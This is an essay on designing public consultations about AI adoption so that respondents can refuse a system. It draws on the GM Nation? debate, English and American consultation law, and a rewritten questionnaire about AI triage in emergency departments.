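Organisers can reply that a panel needs a narrow question, because a broad one leads to vague recommendations that officials can ignore. The Belgian panel is evidence for this. Its organisers asked how AI might develop instead of what the EU should do, because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. Members responded with messages such as "AI must help people without replacing them", which a minister can welcome without changing any policy. On the economy, they wrote that the topic was "extremely broad", that they had not reached a fully developed vision, and that it needed a panel of its own. Petit and Oleart also accept that some narrowing is inevitable.

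But a narrow question can still let a panel reject the use of AI. "Should schools use AI to mark exams, and if so, on what terms?" is much narrower than any of the Belgian questions, yet a panel could give a minister a clear no. Draft guidance from Connected by Data advises organisers to start from a decision and its context rather than the technology. A panel on how to shorten waiting times at a clinic could compare an AI system with longer opening hours and recommend either. Members who preferred longer hours would not have to object to the question first.

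Ireland may soon have to make this choice. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on "how the country should deal with this transformation", according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As a remit, that phrase would be as broad as the Belgian questions and would also treat the transformation as settled. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly, which would have time to consider specific uses of AI one by one and decide whether each should go ahead.

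## Reasons for narrow questions, and rules that keep refusal on the form

Sponsors can have good reasons to ask only how people want AI used. The best is that an elected body may already have decided whether to use it. If a parliament has voted for a system after a public debate and a ministry then reopens the question in a public consultation, a few thousand self-selected people get a second chance to defeat the system, while everyone else had a say only through their representatives.

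This reason fails when a minister or a company's managers made the decision without a vote, or when the vote was about something broader. For example, a parliament that approves a national AI strategy has not decided that a benefits office should score claimants. Even where the reason holds, the sponsor should say who made the decision and when, so that opponents know where to direct their objections.

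Officials also need answers they can act on. The reply "no facial recognition" does not help someone drafting rules on how long police may keep facial images, but the minister who decides whether to go ahead can easily act on it. A form can ask both whether police should use facial recognition and how long they should keep the images, and people who oppose the technology may still have useful views on the second question. The need for usable answers justifies narrow questions only where the sponsor could not carry out a refusal. No Canadian minister, for example, could have stopped every company in the country from using AI.

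A third worry is that a refusal option attracts organised campaigns. A group can tell its supporters to tick "Never" without explaining the rest of the form, so the result may depend on the size of its mailing list. But leaving the option out does not prevent campaigns. In Canada, campaigners boycotted the consultation and published a letter, which made their numbers harder to compare. Supporters of a technology can organise too, and companies have staff to write their submissions. A sponsor who wants to know how common a view is among the public needs a representative survey, whether or not the form has a refusal option.

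A "no" to AI in general may mean little. Someone who ticks "no AI" may still want her bank to use it to detect fraud. A general "yes" is just as vague, though sponsors are less likely to complain about it. It therefore makes sense to ask about one use at a time, as Oakland does when its council votes on each purchase.

### The GM Nation? debate

In 2003 the British government sponsored a debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The debate is a useful test of these arguments because ordinary people helped frame the questions, participants could say no, and campaigners had already fought over the subject for years.

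An advisory commission had recommended the GM debate. Its official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describe how it worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. An independent board, with members from across the range of opinion on GM, oversaw the process. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for people who had not been active on the issue. Participants talked for about three hours about how they saw GM, and the organisers drew on these discussions for the debate's questions.

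The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 20,000 people came to six national meetings, about 40 regional ones and, by the contractors' estimate, more than 600 local ones. Anyone interested could fill in a feedback form, whether or not they had attended a meeting. The campaign site GMWatch reproduced the official analysis of the 36,557 completed forms in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003).

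The form began with 13 statements to agree or disagree with. It then asked people to write down the circumstances in which they would find it acceptable to grow GM crops in the UK. Analysts sorted a random sample of 2,045 forms.

| Answer, in people's own words | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 54% |
| Only if there is no risk of cross-contamination | 18% |
| Only after more research | 13% |
| In any circumstances | 2% |

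The question leaned slightly towards acceptance, since it asked for circumstances in which GM crops would be acceptable, yet more than half of respondents said there were none. In the survey experiments, people seldom volunteered an answer that was missing from a list. The GM question offered no list of answers and was about acceptability itself, and most respondents already had firm views.

Altogether, 49 percent named some condition. With the 54 percent who said "never", that makes 103 percent, so the analysts evidently counted some answers in both groups. An answer such as "Never, unless you can prove it won't spread" fits either one. Whether to count such a person as an outright opponent is a matter of judgement, and the choice shifts the figures by a few percentage points.

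### Campaigners and self-selection in the GM debate

According to GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, a biotechnology industry body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms, and that a statistical analysis had identified them. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim.

The industry's figure probably comes from the official report, which had grouped respondents by the similarity of their answers. It described 47 percent as "implacably" opposed to GM and 32 percent as "somewhat" opposed, which adds up to 79 percent. But people can give similar answers because they hold similar opinions. The organisers also looked for copied text in 200 of the forms and found three with an identical list of questions. A sample of that size is consistent with up to about 4 percent of forms containing copied text, far below 80. (The check could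 not detect people whom a campaign had encouraged to take part but who wrote their own answers.)

The more serious problem was that respondents had selected themselves. To measure the effect, the evaluators commissioned a survey that put statements from the feedback form to 1,363 people, interviewed at home just after the debate. *GM Food*, by the polling company MORI, reports the results, which can be compared with the responses to the form.

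| Statement | Agreed on the feedback form | Agreed in the representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| We do not know enough about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, for example through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |

The participants and the public had nearly the same doubts, but the public was much more likely to see benefits. If the organisers had asked only about concerns, the participants would have looked quite representative.

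In the survey, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. Opposition had been 56 percent in a MORI survey that February and 46 percent in June. The public was therefore moving towards the middle while the debate was supposed to be revealing its hostility. These figures can't establish whether the debate contributed to the shift. The 36 percent is not directly comparable with the 54 percent who wrote "never", because a person can dislike GM food without wanting to ban the crops, or the reverse.

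The organisers had planned their own check, for which they recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and in between its members read about GM and kept diaries. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on public engagement with science, the group members did not want farmers to start growing GM crops soon either. But they favoured delay, while just over half of the self-selected respondents wanted no GM crops at all. Over the fortnight, the group members became surer of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

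The official report used this to argue that the wider public shared the participants' caution, though not their certainty. In the words quoted by FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the technology "should not go ahead without further trials and tests". In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed that the groups could serve as a control. Their objection was reasonable, because 77 people are too few for reliable percentages. The groups are better evidence of how opinions change when people study a subject.

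Both groups opposed early commercial growing. The main difference between them was that one said "never" and the other said "not yet", and a form with a single box for opposition would have hidden it.

### What became of the GM results

The evaluators thought the debate innovative but found serious faults. Rowe and colleagues report that participants did not represent the public well, that the organisers had too little time and money, and that the board wrote down its objectives only after some prompting. The final report was "over-hasty and under-resourced", according to a passage quoted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably less common in the population than the forms suggested.

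Many participants suspected that the government had already decided. The evaluators thought ministers' statements and actions during the debate could have damaged its credibility. Nobody had settled how the results would inform the decision.

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, approved one GM maize in principle, subject to conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. She relied mainly on field trials of how growing each crop affected wildlife. Bayer, the maize's maker, withdrew it a few weeks later, and farmers never grew it commercially in Britain. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence and that the government set its policy for other reasons.

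The case partly supports narrow questions. The government decided crop by crop, but the form had asked about GM crops in general, so ministers could not tell whether people who wanted more research objected to the maize as much as to the oilseed rape. The fear of campaigns was a weaker reason for narrow questions. Self-selection did distort the results, but the evaluators could estimate by how much because they had commissioned a survey that put similar questions to a representative sample.

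### The four Gunning criteria in English law

English judges have had to decide when a public body must tell people about options it does not want. They start from a case of 1985, in which the London borough of Brent planned to close and merge schools. Parents received a short document on 4 or 5 June and had to reply by 15 June. The judge, in a case known as Gunning, overturned the decision and accepted four requirements that the parents' barrister had proposed:

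1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow enough time for both.
4. It must take the responses conscientiously into account before it decides.

None of these rules mentions an option to refuse. But a public body that has already signed a contract for an AI system would struggle to meet the first, and one that describes the system without saying what it would replace might fail the second.

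In 2007 Greenpeace used the same principles against the government's energy policy. Thornton and Edwards's *Power hungry* recounts that ministers had promised in 2003 to hold "the fullest public consultation" before supporting new nuclear power stations. After an energy review in 2006, the government announced that it now supported them. *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a summary by Monckton Chambers, to which one of Greenpeace's barristers belonged, explains why the judge, Jeremy Sullivan, found the process unlawful. The consultation document read like an "issues paper", a survey of topics for discussion, with no proposal on nuclear power and too little information for an intelligent response. It was also misleading about radioactive waste, on which an official committee published its draft report two weeks after the consultation closed.

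The government asked general questions about energy and treated the replies as consultation on whether to build nuclear power stations. A ministry would be doing much the same if it asked how to make AI trustworthy and then cited the answers in support of a particular system.

Under Sullivan's strict test, a consultation is unlawful only if something went "clearly and radically wrong" (extract in *Greenpeace Ltd v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*). He declared the decision unlawful but declined to quash it (The Climate Litigation Database, *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*). The minister responsible, Alistair Darling, accepted the ruling and said the government would consult again (World Nuclear News, *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*). It did so, and in January 2008 it still backed new nuclear power stations.

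### Moseley v Haringey and the options a council left out

The Supreme Court dealt directly with options missing from a consultation in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (Lord Wilson, 2014). Central government had abolished a benefit that helped poor households pay council tax, a local tax on homes. Each council had to design its own replacement with about 10 percent less money. Haringey, in north London, proposed to pass the whole cut on to working-age claimants, so people who had paid nothing would have to pay about a fifth of their bill.

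Haringey council delivered a booklet and questionnaire to 36,000 households. In the booklet, the council wrote that less money from the government "means" less help for claimants. It did not mention that it could instead have raised council tax, cut other services or drawn on its reserves of £76.8 million. In the main question, it asked how far people agreed that it should apply the cut "equally to all recipients of working age".

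This was a "how" question, since it asked only how to share out the reduction. The "elected body has already decided" defence also failed, because Parliament had decided to cut the funding, but only Haringey had decided that claimants should bear the loss. Haringey presented this as if it followed from Parliament's decision.

Of the 1,287 people and organisations who replied, at least 10 suggested cutting services instead and at least 11 suggested a higher council tax. On those counts, fewer than 2 percent named either, though 58 percent of councils in England had absorbed some or all of the cut in such ways. The lower courts had ruled for Haringey because they thought the alternatives would have been reasonably obvious to residents. Lord Wilson thought that, if anything, they were not obvious, because so few people raised them. The survey experiments would lead one to expect the same.

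One reply shows how a refusal can be misunderstood even when somebody reads it. Paul Nicolson, a clergyman and anti-poverty campaigner, wrote that the poorest households could not pay and that he opposed the proposals. The council answered that it was "unclear as to which group you are suggesting we protect". Officials had no category for people who did not want claimants to bear the cut, though they had one for people who wanted to shift it from one group of claimants to another.

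All five judges found the consultation unlawful. Lord Wilson thought fairness required the council to mention briefly the other ways to cover the shortfall and why it had rejected them. He answered the argument that the alternatives were obvious by noting that residents could not have known Haringey's reasons for rejecting them. He was still unsure of those reasons himself after reading the council's evidence. Lord Reed relied more on the purpose of the law, which was to let the public take part in the decision. People needed an outline of the realistic alternatives to do that, but not a detailed discussion.

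Lord Wilson gave Birmingham as an example of a fair approach. Its council also wanted to reduce support, but it told residents that it could keep support at the old level by raising council tax by about 4.4 percent, cutting services, or both. It then asked residents who wanted the council to contribute more how it should find the money.

The legal challenge to Haringey's consultation succeeded, but the scheme stayed in place. It had been running for more than a year by the time of the judgment, and the court thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation when the council was not planning to change the scheme.

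### How far the duty reaches

The duty to mention alternatives is limited. Lord Wilson wrote that fairness "sometimes" requires it, and the judge in a case against Trafford council the following year stressed that word. 4-5 Gray's Inn Square's *There is no alternative*, a barristers' briefing on the Haringey case, reports that the claimant had argued that the council should have asked about raising council tax or using its reserves. Local Government Lawyer's *There is no alternative* explains that courts have also held that a public body need not consult on every possible way to reach its goal, since that would make the process far too long and complicated.

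Authorities have no general duty to consult. A duty arises when a statute requires consultation, when an authority has promised to consult or has regularly done so, or when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Courts have usually assumed that an authority that consults voluntarily must do so properly, but the Court of Appeal left that point open in 2023.

In the same ruling, *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and Others*, Elisabeth Laing (2023) held that the Gunning criteria apply only when an authority is proposing a specific decision that is likely to affect particular people directly. This is the limit that matters most for AI strategies. The government had published a disability strategy in 2021 after a survey that drew 14,000 responses. Disabled people sued, some complaining that the multiple-choice questions gave them no chance to say what would improve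 their lives. They won in the High Court but lost on appeal, because the survey had collected views before any proposal existed and respondents therefore had nothing to comment on. It made no difference that officials had called it a consultation.

Laing's reasoning is sensible, because an authority cannot explain its reasons for a plan it has not made. But it means that a British ministry could run a survey like Canada's, with 26 questions and no draft plan, and probably owe respondents none of the four duties. Officials could still use the survey to establish that the country wants to adopt AI and only needs to know how. When a specific system later came up for decision and the duties applied, they could treat the question of whether to adopt AI as settled.

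If a council proposed an AI system for housing aid and had a duty to consult, it would probably have to tell residents that it could keep the present service and why it preferred not to, because the proposal would be specific and would affect identifiable people. It is less clear whether the Home Office had to explain the alternatives to its plans for police facial recognition. Opponents could argue that people needed to know why ministers had ruled out a ban. The Home Office could reply that it had consulted on a legal framework, and that everybody knew a ban was possible.

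Even at its strongest, the duty covers only what an authority tells people. No judge in these cases required an authority to include a "no" box or to count separately the people who would have ticked it.

### The American duty to answer comments

American federal agencies have a firmer duty when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually publish its proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain the rule it adopts. Courts also require it to consider obvious alternatives and respond to significant comments, meaning those that raise a point that could change the outcome. One agency decided to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the decision because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

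English law mainly requires the authority to tell people about alternatives at the start of the process, while American law mainly requires the agency to answer people's comments at the end. The American approach does more for somebody whose answer the questions leave out. She can write it in, and if she gives good reasons and the agency ignores them, a court may strike down the rule. But the number of people who object carries little weight, so ten thousand people who write only "no" may get a single paragraph in reply, or none.

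The duty to ask for comments also does not cover most of the decisions in which people would want to refuse AI. The Act exempts contracts and grants, so an agency can buy an AI system without first asking for comments. It exempts general statements of policy too. The duty does not apply to requests for information, such as the one the White House issued in 2025 on rules that hinder AI, because they are not rules. A 1993 executive order requires agencies writing major rules to consider not regulating, but when a rule would limit the use of AI, not regulating leaves the AI in use without those limits.

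### Measures that protect a refusal

Since the law requires so little, it is mostly up to the people who design the form to include refusal as an answer. Some measures for doing this have good experimental support from surveys on other subjects, while the evidence for others comes from individual consultations.

Asking an open question before any closed ones keeps the sponsor's categories out of people's answers. The GM organisers asked the closed questions first. Respondents saw a statement about the risk of contaminating other crops, and 95 percent agreed with it. Later, 18 percent named contamination in their own words as the thing that mattered. Some would have thought of it anyway, but nobody can say how many. The usual objection to open questions is that the answers take a lot of work to read. The GM analysts reduced that work by coding a random sample of about one form in 18, which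 gave a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. A sample is good enough for counting views, but somebody should still read the rest for arguments that only one person has made.

A consultation should offer at least two degrees of refusal, "not at all" and "not until a condition is met". Respondents to the European Commission's questionnaire on facial recognition used this distinction, and the GM groups showed that it can separate committed opponents from a more hesitant public. The conditional option should avoid loaded phrases such as "until it is proven safe".

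Before the consultation opens, the sponsor can run a split-ballot pretest, with and without the refusal option, to estimate how much opposition would be hidden by leaving that option out. This is the best-supported measure, and it would cost little for a ministry that already commissions surveys. The pretest cannot establish which version is right, so the sponsor should publish both results.

The summary should report refusals separately from concerns and calls for regulation. The GM report did this, so people can still argue about its 54 percent more than 20 years later. Haringey's reply to Nicolson shows what can happen otherwise. Coders also need a rule for mixed answers such as "never, unless", and should publish both the rule and the number of answers it affected.

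Publishing the raw answers, with names and personal details removed, lets others check the count. BetaKit could do its count because Canada released its answers. Researchers who had the GM forms could compare them with a representative sample, and *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) used more than 36,000 responses to study how self-selection had biased them. Publication can still compromise privacy, since a person describing her treatment at a small hospital may be recognisable even without her name. It also doesn't add the views of people who never responded.

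The last measure is a reasoned reply, in which the sponsor says what it decided about the refusals and why. The sponsor need not agree with them. A ministry could write that 30 percent of respondents wanted no system, that a representative survey put the figure at 12 percent, and that it will go ahead because the present service makes more mistakes. Opponents could then dispute the 12 percent or the claim about mistakes. There is little evidence that replies increase trust, but participants in the GM debate were cynical at least partly because there was no agreed link between the debate and the decision.

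### A leading question rewritten

Suppose a regional health authority copies the style of Canada's question about adoption and asks: "What are the main barriers to AI adoption in our emergency departments, and how can we accelerate responsible uptake?" A more neutral version needs some background first:

> Nurses in our emergency departments now decide how urgently each patient needs a doctor. We are considering an AI system that would suggest a priority for each patient. It would cost $2 million over three years. We have not decided whether to buy it. If we don't buy it, nurses will keep deciding as they do now, and the money will stay in the budget for emergency care.

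The form could then ask three questions:

1. What, if anything, would you change about how we decide which patients to see first?
2. Which answer is closest to your view of the AI system?
   - Do not use it in emergency departments
   - Do not use it until a condition is met (please say which)
   - Use it only in some hospitals or for some patients (please say which)
   - Use it in all emergency departments, with extra rules
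   - Use it in all emergency departments, under the rules we have now
   - Another answer (please say what)
   - Don't know
3. If we do use the system, what rules should apply? You can answer this whatever you chose in question 2, and we will not count your answer as support.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| One system in one place replaces "AI adoption" | The authority can carry out a "no" to this system, and people can give it without rejecting AI elsewhere |
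| "Barriers" goes | The word implies that somebody should remove them |
| "Accelerate" and "responsible" go | The first assumes use, and hardly anybody favours irresponsible uptake |
| The background gives the cost and the fallback | People can see what refusing would leave in place, as Birmingham's residents could |
| An open question comes first and does not mention AI in its wording | People can name a different problem, such as too few nurses |
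| Two answers refuse the system, one limits it and two accept it widely | Opponents and supporters have the same number of answers |
| Respondents fill in the condition themselves | The authority does not put a frightening or reassuring one in their heads |
| Rules have a separate question | Opponents can give advice without appearing as supporters |

The new version still has weaknesses. The background mentions the AI system before the open question, so some people who would have complained about waiting times will write about AI instead. An online form could avoid this by showing the first question on its own page. The limited-use answer is in the middle of the list and may attract people who want to seem moderate. A pretest that left it out for a random half of respondents could show which answers its supporters would choose instead. Reversing the order for half of respondents would not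 help, because the limited-use answer would still be in the middle.

The wording is also honest only if the authority has not yet decided. If it has already signed a contract, it should remove the sentence claiming that the decision is still open, state what leaving the contract would cost, and ask whether people want it to leave at that price.
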